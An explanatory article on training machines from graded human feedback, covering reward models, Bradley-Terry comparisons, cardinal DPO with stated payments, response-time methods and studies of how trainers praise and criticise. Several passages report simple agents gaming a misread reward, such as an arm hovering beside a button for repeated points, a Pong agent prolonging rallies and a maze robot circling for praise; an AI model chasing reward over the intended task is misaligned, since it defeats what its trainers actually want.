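# Graded human approval and disapproval as a training signal for machines

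## What is graded human feedback, and how does a machine learn from it?

Graded human feedback is a person's judgement of how good or bad a machine's behaviour was, given on a scale with more than two steps. A learning algorithm uses this judgement to change the behaviour. A score from 0 to 10 is graded, and so is a judgement that one answer is "slightly better" than another. Feedback that can only be "good" or "bad" is binary. The rater is the person who gives the feedback, either while watching the machine live or from recordings. In research papers, the rater is also called a "trainer", "labeller" or "overseer".

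Machines learn from graded human feedback through reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, guided by a score for each attempt. A programmer usually writes the formula for that score, but for many tasks nobody knows how. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The formula would have to calculate the score from the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear what it should reward. A simple formula that only roughly captures the goal can lead to behaviour that scores well but spoils the egg. People who could not write the formula can still judge how well the egg turned out.

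### A robot arm and a scale from 0 to 10

A robot arm might learn to press a button by making one short movement at a time, with a person typing a score from 0 to 10 after each movement. The positions of the arm and the button make up the state, and the movement is the action. The arm's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in a given state, and learning means changing that rule. The rule may be partly random, so when the button is on its right, the arm might move right three-quarters of the time and left the rest.

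The reward is the number that the learning algorithm tries to collect as much of as possible. In the simplest arrangement it is just the rater's score. Suppose the arm needs three movements and the rater types 4, 6 and 10. The return, the total reward over the whole attempt, is then 20. Designers often make later rewards count for less, multiplying each by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for every step of delay:

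return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The attempt is worth 4 + 5.4 + 8.1 = 17.5 with γ = 0.9, but 4 with γ = 0, because then only the next score counts.

The value of a state is the average return the arm will collect if it starts there and follows its policy. The value of an action in that state is the average return if the arm takes that action first and then follows its policy. The advantage of an action is its value minus the value of the state. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a beginner's guide to the field, writes this as A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

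Suppose the arm's average return is 17 if it first moves right and 9 if it first moves left, and its later movements don't change during training. Early in training, the arm goes right one time in four, so its expected return is 11 and going right has an advantage of 6. Later, it goes right three times in four, so its expected return is 15. Going right then has an advantage of 2, and going left has an advantage of −6. The advantage of going right has shrunk because the arm has got better, even though going right still leads to an average return of 17.

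It is unclear which of these quantities a rater has in mind when typing an 8. The score could be a reward for that instant, a forecast of how the attempt will end, or a remark that the arm did better than usual. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that two well-known methods for live teaching interpret the score differently, with TAMER treating it as the value of the action and COACH as its advantage.

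Treating scores as plain reward can also teach the wrong behaviour. Suppose the attempt ends when the arm presses the button, and the rater, wanting to encourage it, gives a 6 to every movement that stays close. The arm gets 10 once for pressing the button, but it can get 6 again and again by hovering beside it, which adds up to far more without discounting. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, therefore distinguish the learning objective, which is what the algorithm maximises, from the task objective, which is what the person wants done. Many agents in their experiments did well on the learning objective and badly on the task.

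### Order, distance and comparison

Raters using an eleven-point scale may not treat the steps between numbers as equal. Feedback is ordinal if the numbers give only an order, so that a 4 is better than a 3 by some unknown amount. It is cardinal if the distances between numbers are also meaningful, so that the step from 3 to 5 is as large as the step from 5 to 7. The distinction doesn't arise for binary feedback, because two values have only one gap between them.

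The difference can change which behaviour scores best. Suppose a rater gives 3 to a movement that misses the button, 5 to one that grazes it and 7 to one that half presses it. One policy always grazes the button, and another misses and half presses it equally often. Both average 5. But if the rater thinks a graze is hardly better than a miss, scores of 3, 4 and 7 would reflect that better, and the erratic policy would have the higher average, 5 to 4. If the rater thinks a graze is nearly as good as a half press, the scores might be 3, 6 and 7, and the steady policy would have the higher average, 6 to 5. The order of the three movements is the same in every case. An algorithm that adds or averages scores therefore assumes that they are cardinal, meaning that the distances between them are meaningful, whatever the rater intended.

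A separate matter is whether the rater judges one behaviour or two. The two distinctions cross, and papers that speak of "preferences" or "ratings" don't always make clear which cell they are in:

| | Two possible answers | More than two, in order |
|---|---|---|
| One movement | "good", "bad" | 0 to 10 |
| Two movements side by side | "A is better", "B is better" | "A is much better", "A is slightly better", and so on |

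How much better a rater finds one of two options is the preference strength, and the lower right cell records it.

To score a single movement, the rater has to remember a standard and apply it consistently. A movement that earned an 8 in the first five minutes may earn a 5 once the rater has seen better ones. Kaufmann and colleagues describe this as a lack of grounding, which leaves consistency entirely up to the rater. In a comparison, the rater judges each option against the other. However, the two options must be comparable, which is awkward if the button was in a different place each time, and a single choice conveys little information. It also doesn't show whether either option was any good, since the preferred one may only be the better of two bad attempts.

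### Two routes from judgement to learning

The direct method uses each score as soon as it arrives. If the arm moves right and the rater types 8, the algorithm makes a rightward movement more likely in that state; a 2, well below the usual score, makes it less likely. This method is easy to build, but the machine can practice only as long as a person is willing to keep scoring it. Christiano and colleagues call it prohibitively expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and Kaufmann and colleagues add that learning stalls whenever the algorithm has to wait for the next score.

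The alternative is to train a reward model, a function that predicts the rater's judgements and supplies rewards in their place. The arm practises for a while under its current policy while a computer records it, and the rater scores a small sample of the recordings. An algorithm then fits the reward model to the stored scores. Ordinary regression, which looks for the function whose predictions are closest to those scores, is enough. The arm can then practise all night using predicted scores, while the rater returns occasionally to judge its newer movements. Knox and Stone combined the approaches by fitting a reward model during a live session.

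In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people judged less than 1% of what the agents did. Contractors compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long and took three to five seconds over each pair, so a whole task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. On a set of simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 judgements nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning agents that had access to the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari video games, with 5,500 judgements each. In Qbert, the agent never learned to beat the first level from human judgements, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

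A reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what raters have judged, and a policy's behaviour keeps moving away from that during training. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the judgements at the start of training. In the tennis-like game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, which led to very long rallies. Raters therefore judge new behaviour as training proceeds, and the reward model is refitted using their new judgements.

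Comparisons need one more step than scores, because "A is better than B" contains no number for a regression to aim at. The usual answer is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each behaviour has a hidden score r, and that the difference between two scores fixes the probability that a rater picks one over the other:

p(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If two clips have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater picks either one is 50%. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring clip's chance to about 73%, a lead of 2 to about 88%, and a lead of 3 to about 95%. The algorithm looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If the model currently has A one point ahead and the rater picks A, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater picks B, the penalty is 1.31, and the algorithm narrows the gap. For a clip with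 many steps, the score r is the sum of the predicted rewards at each step, so the algorithm can use judgments of whole clips to learn a reward for every movement in them.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Because the scale has no natural zero, Christiano and colleagues shifted and rescaled their rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant spread. People make mistakes even when the better option is obvious, so they also adjusted the formula to assume a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which keeps the predicted probability from rising above 95%. The hidden scores may measure how strongly people prefer A, or only how predictably they choose it.

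### From the child machine to graded labels

Alan Turing experimented on paper with teaching machines by reward and punishment, at a time when the only electronic computer that could store its own program was a small prototype in Manchester. Copeland and Proudfoot (1996), in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, reconstruct the "P-type" machine of his 1948 report. Its table of behaviour starts out full of gaps. When the machine reaches a gap, it fills it with a random 0 or 1 and marks the entry as tentative. A pleasure signal from the trainer makes all tentative entries permanent, and a pain signal erases them all. After adding an external memory, Turing trained such a machine to be universal, able in principle to carry out any computation. He still found the method "perhaps a little disappointing", because it required considerable intelligence from the trainer and was little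 like teaching a child. The signals were also coarse, since each applied to every recent choice at once and the trainer could not mark one choice as somewhat better than another.

This experiment is behind a remark in Turing (1950), the article that introduced the imitation game. Turing proposed building a machine that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, but thought that rewards and punishments could be only part of the education. He reasoned that if a pupil has nothing else to go on, the amount of information it receives is no more than the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up very sore. Teachers also need "unemotional" channels, such as a language for giving orders.

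In present-day terms, Turing's limit is one bit per signal. A score from 0 to 10 has eleven possible values, so it can carry up to log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, and it carries less if the rater uses only half the scale or uses some scores more often than others. Even at that maximum, a child taught only by scores would still need many of them.

Half a century later, a program named Cobot learned directly from the public's feedback. Cobot lived in LambdaMOO, a text-only online world whose users act by typing verbs. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, in *Cobot*, gave it nine possible actions, such as introducing two users to each other, starting a word game or keeping quiet, and let anyone present reward or punish it. Feedback given before Cobot's next action counted towards its last one. The feedback was graded because commands differed in weight and repeated commands added up. A "reward" or "punish"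 command had full weight, while a playful "hug" or "spank" had less.

Over five months in 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, roughly one for every twenty actions. Most users lost interest quickly, with 218 giving feedback 20 times or fewer. For nearly every user, Cobot's learned policy stayed close to random choice. But one user gave feedback 594 times, mostly in favour of a word game called a roll call, and the policy Cobot learned for that user chose roll calls 99% of the time.

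The average reward nevertheless fell over the months. Isbell and colleagues suggest that users' tastes changed, so a joke they enjoyed in May might annoy them in September, and that satisfied users stopped rewarding what they liked. A programmed reward doesn't change or stop in this way, and standard algorithms rely on that.

Later researchers trained robots, Tetris-playing programs and a simulated cook from live human reward, but a second line of work used comparisons instead of scores. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups independently introduced learning from comparisons of behaviour in 2011. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues scaled the idea up to large neural networks and taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. They chose comparisons because they had found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent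 scores.

That was their working experience, but their experiment on the point tested something else. They replaced the human with a program that knew the true reward, then fitted one reward model to the program's exact total for each clip and another to its comparisons between clips. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, while neither method was consistently better on the Atari games. Human inconsistency cannot explain the result, because a program that reports true totals is perfectly consistent. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the rewards varied too much in size for the regression to work well. The result is evidence against fitting a reward model to raw scores, but it doesn't establish how useful a person's grades are.

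Comparisons became the standard, but researchers have criticized how little information each one carries. Kaufmann and colleagues cite work by Tien and colleagues (2023) in which this led reward models to rely on irrelevant features. Graded labels have come back in several forms. Wilde and colleagues (2021) let people say how strongly they prefer one option instead of only choosing between two. Huang and colleagues (2023) had raters separate ordinary good or bad actions from those that achieve or ruin the goal, then turned the labels into numbers and fitted a reward model by regression. Cabi and colleagues (2020) introduced "reward sketching", in which a person watches a recording and draws a curve with the mouse, higher where things go well. For the robot arm, the curve would climb as the arm nears the button and drop when it overshoots, so every instant of the attempt would get a grade.

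## Why does the strength of approval matter, and can it be recovered from simple choices?

The behaviour that scores best can change while the order of the grades stays the same, as with the robot arm's misses, grazes and half presses. The size of the middle grade represents something the rater could report, namely how likely a good result must be before they would gamble on it. Suppose "bad" is 0, "good" is 10, and the arm can choose between a steady movement, which always gives an okay result, and a gamble between bad and good. A 7 for "okay" means that the rater would accept the gamble only if its chance of a good result were above 70%, while a 3 means that anything above 30% would do. At even odds, an algorithm that averages the grades therefore learns the steady movement in the first case and the gamble in the second. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in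 Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows more generally that a person's choices between gambles over whole behaviours determine the return of each behaviour, except for the zero point and the unit. Simple choices can therefore reveal the strength of approval, provided that some of them are between gambles. In practice, raters usually choose between two finished clips or answers, which gives only the order.

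An algorithm could try to do without numerical rewards. *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method that records how often each tier of result occurs instead of adding up rewards. The algorithm still needs a rule for comparing two such records. One obvious rule is to prefer the action more likely to give the better result when each is tried once. This rule ranks the steady movement and the gamble equally at even odds, and prefers the gamble whenever its chance of a good result exceeds 50%. Coding "okay" as 5 would lead to the same decisions, so the rule still makes an assumption about the distances between tiers, though a less visible one.

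The order of preference is enough when the result of every action is certain and the system is free to take the best one, because it makes no difference how much better that action is. The strength of approval matters when results depend on chance, or when improving one thing makes another worse.

### A theorem about trade-offs

Training a language model involves trade-offs of this kind. A change that improves the answers to some prompts (the questions and instructions that users type) can worsen the answers to others. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with two models and three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer, while model B leaves the error in but has better spelling and style on the other two prompts. B wins on two prompts and A on one. But if the medical correction is worth 100 and the other improvements are worth 0.2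 each, A is ahead by 100 to 0.4.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always avoid this mistake if its only data are comparisons between responses. In their set-up, a model assigns each prompt a probability distribution over possible responses, and the developer has a preference over whole models. The algorithm has to pick the developer's favourite from a feasible set, meaning the models that training can reach. Its data are a list of any length, and each entry contains a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response is better. No algorithm can pick the favourite for every feasible set and every possible preference.

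The proof uses two models and two imaginary developers. Model A gives the better response to a medical prompt, and model B gives the better response to a spelling prompt. Both developers agree on this, but one cares more about the medical prompt and prefers A, while the other cares more about the spelling prompt and prefers B. Their labels are identical, so an algorithm trained on either set picks the same model, which is wrong for one of them. More data doesn't help, because the two developers would agree on every further comparison too.

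Whitfill and Slocum assume that the developer can rank any two models, that the ranking has no cycles or sudden jumps, and that blending two models with a third in the same proportion doesn't change which of the two is better. The impossibility result hardly depends on these assumptions, since allowing a wider range of preferences would only make the algorithm's task harder. They matter for the remedy because they imply that a model's value is the sum, over prompts, of the value of its responses. A developer who wanted the model's answers to be consistent with each other would not fit these assumptions, because the value of one answer would then depend on the others.

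The theorem rules out an algorithm that is always right, but it doesn't establish how often comparisons lead to the wrong model. It also depends on which models training can reach. If one of them gave the best response to every prompt, comparisons would be enough to find it.

It also covers only comparisons between responses to the same prompt. A rater could instead say which of two improvements matters more, the medical correction or the better spelling. That answer is also purely ordinal, but it is enough to tell the two developers apart. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1955 result that, under reasonable assumptions, such rankings of differences determine all the hidden scores except for their zero point and unit. Choices between gambles on responses to a single prompt would not be enough, because they determine the distances within that prompt but not how much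 one prompt counts against another. The usual data include no questions that span two prompts, and raters can answer such questions without giving numbers.

Whitfill and Slocum checked whether trade-offs occur in practice by following a training run that used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. They tracked the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions, on 100 comparisons held out of training. The average loss fell, but for 27% of the prompts it ended higher than it began. Some of those rises may be ordinary training noise rather than forced trade-offs.

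### Strength from the frequency of choices

Real raters, unlike the labels in the theorem, make mistakes, and how often they do can indicate how far apart two options are. If a rater chooses between A and B many times, the Bradley-Terry formula can be solved for A's lead over B, which is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of choices that go to A.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in the ideal case where raters' errors follow the formula exactly and the data are unlimited, comparisons between stretches of behaviour determine the reward for every step that can occur. A rater who never made a mistake would reveal only the order of the options, whereas errors also reveal the distances between them, because they become rarer as the gap grows. But Skalse and colleagues warn that the result relies very heavily on this exact form of noise, and that many other kinds of error would reveal no distances.

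Whitfill and Slocum doubt that raters' actual errors have much to do with importance. In one of their examples, two responses are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake. In another, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. In both cases, raters would pick the better response almost every time, so the formula would treat the two improvements as equally important. This seems right, so hidden scores that nobody has checked against anything else measure how predictable a choice is, which may not match how much the person cares.

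In practice, preference datasets typically compare any two responses only once, so they don't show how often raters would prefer one to the other, and a reward model has to estimate this from similar pairs. Repeating every question would help with close calls but not much with strong preferences. A 99% share means a lead of 4.6 points, and a 99.9% share means a lead of 6.9. Distinguishing one mistake in 100 from one in 1,000 takes hundreds of repetitions of a question that the rater finds obvious. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) prove in *Preference Learning with Response Time* that, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the error of estimates from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards.

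Another of Whitfill and Slocum's arguments is weaker. They collected direct statements of strength and count the results as evidence against the Bradley-Terry formula, because the values cluster more tightly around the middle, with thinner tails, than the formula's logistic curve. But that curve describes the noise in repeated choices between the same two options. The stated values mostly reflect how the true gaps vary from one pair to the next, which the curve does not restrict.

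Pooling choices from many people also distorts the result. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A by 3 points and 40% prefer B by 10. On average, B is ahead by 2.2 points. But A's supporters pick A about 95% of the time and B's supporters almost never do, so A wins 57% of all choices and the Bradley-Terry formula puts A ahead by 0.3. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, explain that this error doesn't shrink as data accumulate. With mixed raters, the Bradley-Terry estimate settles on the Borda ranking, which orders options by how often people choose them over the alternatives, regardless of how strongly anyone feels.

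### Asking people how much

The obvious alternative is to ask people how strong their preference is. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) showed people two paths a robot could take to serve a drink, with a slider between them. The middle meant no preference and either end meant a strong one. The researchers assumed that the slider's distance from the middle is proportional to the gap in reward until it reaches an end, and that people differ in how large a gap makes them move it all the way. If the reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed and height, a choice between two paths only rules out the weights that would favour the other path. A slider position short of the end gives an equation the weights must satisfy, which narrows them down much further.

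In a driving simulation with artificial users, the slider learned the users' weights more accurately than a three-way choice that included "about equal", as this reasoning predicts. After 20 questions selected to be as informative as possible, the similarity between learned and true weights was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with the three-way choice, where 1 is a perfect match.

Tests with 18 and then 14 people were less clear. After ten questions of each kind, the rewards learned from sliders better predicted each person's answers to further questions, but those answers were also slider positions, which gave the slider an advantage. People did not rate the robot behaviour learned from sliders significantly higher, and they found the choices easier to use and about as expressive. People were also imprecise with the slider, and Wilde and colleagues assumed noise of 0.35 on a scale from −1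 to 1, compared with 0.1 in the simulation.

A slider also has no unit. For the same strength of approval, one person may move it halfway and another three-quarters of the way, and the same person may use the scale differently for a medical question and a spelling question. Verbal degrees such as "slightly better" have the same problem. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) treats them as ordered categories with boundaries that the algorithm learns.

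Whitfill and Slocum therefore used money. Their raters stated their willingness to pay, the most they would be happy to spend to get the better response instead of the worse one. At any higher price, they would rather keep the money and have the worse response. The training algorithm then looks for rewards whose differences match the payments as closely as possible:

minimise the sum of (r(better) − r(worse) − payment)²

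Whitfill and Slocum prove that maximising the average of these rewards leads to the developer's favourite model, provided that there are payments for every possible pair of responses and that the rater's payments exactly reflect the developer's values. The method works because money measures preferences on the same scale for every prompt. If a rater would pay $100 for the medical correction and 20 cents for better spelling, the model should prioritise the correction when it can't have both.

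Whitfill and Slocum's dataset contains more than 25,000 items, each with a prompt and two responses, taken from existing collections of conversations. Five hired raters, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, supplied the values. They said informally that stating a payment took about 6 to 10% longer than only choosing the better response. The values look sensible in the examples Whitfill and Slocum give. One rater valued getting a full explanation of common data structures instead of a spreadsheet error message at 6.34, and a slightly more formal and informative definition of "nuclear family" at 0.13. For some items, raters valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in money.

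Whitfill and Slocum tested whether payments add information by training one model on the payments and another on the plain choices, then comparing each model's reward gaps with payments that neither had been trained on. The model trained on payments had a 55.92% lower squared error. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test used the same kind of label that this model was trained on. Part of the difference in error could appear even if the size of each payment were random. A model trained on payments learns their typical size, which plain choices don't reveal, so the other model may have a larger error simply because its numbers are on a different scale.

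Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues propose a measure that would avoid this, the correlation between the sizes of the true and predicted gaps. Doubling all the scores doesn't change this correlation.

### Does training on payments produce better models?

The training experiments are more informative. They compare ordinary DPO with a version that aims at the stated payments, cardinal DPO.

In one experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, so a person could judge the models as a whole. Raters gave choices and payments for each prompt and then said which model they preferred overall. Cardinal DPO picked the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases and ordinary DPO in 83.3%. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, cardinal DPO was right 92% of the time and ordinary DPO 33%, with ties counting as right for both. This result bears most directly on the theorem, and it also shows that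 ordinary comparisons usually led to the right model. Whitfill and Slocum disclose that they piloted several versions of the procedure and expanded one after promising results, which tends to inflate the result. Raters who had just priced three improvements may also have added up those prices when they judged the models.

Another experiment replaced the raters with a reward model that supplied the exact gap for each pair. Cardinal DPO reached about 50% higher average reward than ordinary DPO, and did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO did after more than 14,000. The advantage came from pairs with medium and large gaps, while the two methods were about equal on pairs with small gaps. The experiment shows how much exact knowledge of strength would help, but provides no evidence that people can supply it.

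The last experiment used the human payments to train a language model with 7 billion parameters:

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the response that raters preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
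| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the argument, since cardinal DPO gives up some style for substance. But the differences are small and reported without error margins, and both methods are close to chance on the plain measure. One training setting, which controls how far the model may move from its starting point, had a larger effect than the choice of method. With a looser setting, cardinal DPO favoured the preferred response 65% of the time and ordinary DPO 50%, and with a tighter one both fell to 34%. It is somewhat reassuring that cardinal DPO was ahead on the payment-weighted measure at all three settings. The two methods scored almost the same on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

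### What a stated payment leaves out

The raters stated what they would pay but did not actually pay it. Whitfill and Slocum defend this by citing a 2005 meta-analysis, from which they conclude that real and hypothetical payments differ little. Exaggerating every value by the same factor would change no decisions, but exaggerating some values more than others could. For example, people may overstate what they would pay to correct a medical error, because that is the answer a decent person gives, and be more honest about a spelling error.

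The method also requires utility to be linear in money, so that an improvement the rater would pay $100 for is worth exactly a hundred times as much as one they would pay $1 for. This is plausible for small sums but doubtful for corrections that could save a life, because raters cannot offer more than they can afford. A rater who reads a stranger's medical question also would not suffer from a wrong answer, so they may be willing to pay far less than the patient would.

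Adjusting for differences between raters creates another problem. Some raters name larger sums than others, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's values by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the values are. They justify this with a theorem that rescaling rewards does no harm. But the theorem applies only when all rewards are rescaled by the same number, and here each rater's values are divided by a different one. Suppose one rater judges serious errors and states payments of 10, 20 and 30, while another judges matters of style and states 1, 2 and 3. After the division, both have 1, 2 and 3. The division removes the difference between raters whether it arises because one uses bigger numbers, saw more important cases or really does care more.

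Only one person rated each item in the training data, so no second rating could correct this. On a small separate set, raters agreed about 67% of the time, which shows that even the direction of a preference is noisy.

### Strength from response times

People tend to decide quickly when they have a strong preference and slowly when the options are nearly equal. Recording the response time takes almost no effort, and the rater doesn't have to answer another question. Economists have used this pattern for some time. In *Time will tell* (2018), Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer developed a way to recover preferences from noisy choices using response times.

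Most of this work relies on the drift-diffusion model from psychology. It describes a decision as a randomly wandering quantity that starts at zero and drifts towards the better option. The drift is as fast as the preference is strong. When the quantity reaches an upper threshold the person picks A, and when it reaches a lower one the person picks B. Ignoring the time gives back the Bradley-Terry formula. Including it gives a simple equation, which Sawarni and colleagues use. If the thresholds are at 1 and −1, and a choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as −1, then:

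strength of preference = average choice / average time

The equation helps most where choices are least informative. If the strength doubles from 3 to 6, the share of people who pick A rises from 99.8% to just over 99.999%, too small a change to notice in ordinary data, but the average response time halves, from 0.33 to 0.17 in the model's units. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) likewise treats response times as a complement where choices carry little information.

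A dataset with one comparison per pair has no average time to put into the equation, so an algorithm has to estimate it from similar pairs. Sawarni and colleagues designed a loss function in which small errors in that estimate have almost no effect on the learned reward. The error in the learned reward then grows polynomially with the size of the rewards, rather than exponentially as it does with choices alone. Their tests included a collection of about 500,000 generated images. But a computer generated all the choices and times from the drift-diffusion model, so the tests show only that the method works if people behave as the model predicts.

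Echenique and colleagues apply the same idea to mixed raters. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025), by Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, presented an earlier method that gave fast estimates when the thresholds were known. The newer method estimates the thresholds from the response times, then weights each choice by how long it took. They prove that the result approaches the true average preference as data accumulate, even if every rater is anonymous and makes only one choice.

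They tested it on real decisions by 98 people, who had chosen between a smaller sum of money today and $10 after a delay of up to a year. The target was the average of the preferences estimated separately for each person. With 5,000 choices, the estimate that used response times had a similarity of about 0.998 to the target, and the estimate from choices alone levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. Response times therefore reduced the bias, but in this case it was small even without them.

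The proof also requires everyone to have the same thresholds. A cautious person who waits for more evidence before deciding will be slow even with a strong preference, and the method will treat that slowness as indifference. Comparing how strongly two people feel therefore assumes that they are equally cautious, much as comparing their payments assumes that money means the same to both.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues avoid this assumption by comparing response times only among answers from the same rater. Their method ranks each rater's comparisons by speed and trains the reward model to predict a larger gap in reward between the two options when the rater answered faster. It uses only the ranking, so the exact times don't matter. In simulations, it matched a model trained on choices alone with 61 to 83% as much data.

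They then tried it on human judgements of language-model answers, using a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers had judged answers to more than 5,000 prompts. They compared three signs of preference strength on a separate benchmark for reward models. Response times did not help, possibly because the workers also had to rate several qualities and write justifications, so the recorded times included much more than the decision. Using the workers' own statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" raised the score by 0.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Using agreement among the four people who judged each pair raised it by 3.0 points, and the resulting model matched the choice-only model with about 30% fewer pairs.

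Agreement is a choice frequency counted across people instead of across repetitions, so the spelling-mistake objection applies because everyone can agree about something trivial. Measuring agreement also requires several people to judge the same pair. Yet on this dataset it was the only one of the three signals that clearly improved the reward model.

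## What do people mean when they praise or criticise a learning machine?

A person teaching a machine live may want to judge what it has just done, but also to guide its next step, encourage it or break a bad habit. The algorithm receives all of this as the same kind of number, which early systems treated like any other reward. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, tested whether people use it as one.

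In one experiment, 18 people tried to teach a simulated kitchen robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The robot had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. Participants could not give orders. They could only send positive or negative messages, by dragging the mouse up or down to set a grade from −1 to 1. They could also click on an object to show what a message was about, but the algorithm did not use this information and treated every message as a reward for the whole state of the kitchen. All but one of the participants taught the robot the task.

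The instructions described the messages as feedback, so a message about an object should have concerned the object the robot had just used. For eight participants, fewer than half of these messages did. In the clearest evidence that people were not just commenting on the past, 15 of the 18 participants praised the empty bowl or tray while it sat on the shelf, although leaving it there is not a step towards a cake. Many said in interviews that they used such messages to point out what the robot should use next. The algorithm could credit praise only to what had already happened, so a participant who praised the bowl to mean "pick this up" might have strengthened the act of putting it down.

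Participants also praised more than they criticised. On average, 69.8% of their messages were positive, and most participants favoured praise even in the first quarter of the session, long before the robot behaved correctly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have treated the robot as a pupil who needs encouragement. Alternatively, they may have stopped criticising the robot because it didn't visibly react to criticism.

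People also changed how they taught as they worked out how the robot learned. The number of messages per action rose over the first three quarters of the session, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected participants to send fewer as the novelty wore off. Participants explained that they had realised their messages helped, though the improvement showed only later. Many also tried pointing at objects and stopped when it seemed to make no difference.

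### How general is the tilt towards praise?

Later experimenters mostly left out the option of pointing at objects, so the finding about guidance has been tested less than the finding that people praise more than they criticise. Knox and Stone looked for this imbalance in two earlier experiments, in which 27 people had taught a program to play Tetris and 19 had taught a simulated car to climb a hill. Of the 46 trainers, 45 gave more praise than criticism in total, and one gave equal amounts. The 45 included eight Tetris trainers whose programs could not clear even ten lines a game.

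But the balance of praise and criticism depends on the learner. Knox and Stone also had 42 people teach a simulated robot to find water in a small maze, and varied how much the robot's algorithm counted future rewards. When it counted only the next reward (γ = 0), every trainer gave more praise than criticism. When it counted future rewards fully or almost fully (γ = 1 or 0.99), most trainers gave more criticism. Such a robot can collect praise by going round in circles, which gives the trainer more to criticise. One trainer, whose robot had a γ of 0.9, reported that the reward key had little effect and only the punishment key worked. People may use more of whichever signal gets a response, which would also fit the second explanation of what happened in the kitchen.

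Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, found no bias towards praise when 39 people graded isolated steps. Each of the 24 steps came from a different virtual dog, and together they covered every possible move on a small grid, right and wrong. The average grade was −0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. So people do not always grade generously, and the bias may have more to do with teaching one learner over time.

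### Does the same action always earn the same grade?

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites several studies in which trainers gave less feedback as learning went on, the opposite of what happened in the kitchen. The trainers may have been getting tired, or they may have been judging each action against what the learner usually did. To separate the two explanations, MacGlashan and colleagues showed people the same step from learners with different histories.

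Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile quickly without stepping on green ones. The researchers told them that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this and showed them examples. A bad dog walked straight across the green tiles, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. The dog behaved as described in the first two runs, but in the third run every dog took the detour. Participants graded each step on a slider from −50, a mild electric shock, to 50, praise and treats.

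People gave the first step of the third run an average grade of 9.8 if their dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. The sign of the grade therefore depended on what the dog had done before. Neither tiredness nor a fixed reward for each action can explain this.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles an action's advantage, meaning how much better or worse it is than the learner's usual behaviour. This would explain several useful teaching habits. Praise fades as a good action becomes normal, so the trainer can gradually stop. Big improvements get more praise than small ones, which shows the learner what matters most. A second-best action gets praise while it is an improvement and criticism once the learner can do better, so the feedback always guides the learner towards better actions.

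The averages fit this proposal only in part. For a dog that always takes the detour, one more detour has an advantage of zero, but people gave it an average of −18.3. That grade was at least as harsh as the one they gave the good dog for getting worse. They may have been annoyed that the dog had ignored two rounds of correction. Grades also varied widely within each group, with standard deviations above 20 points.

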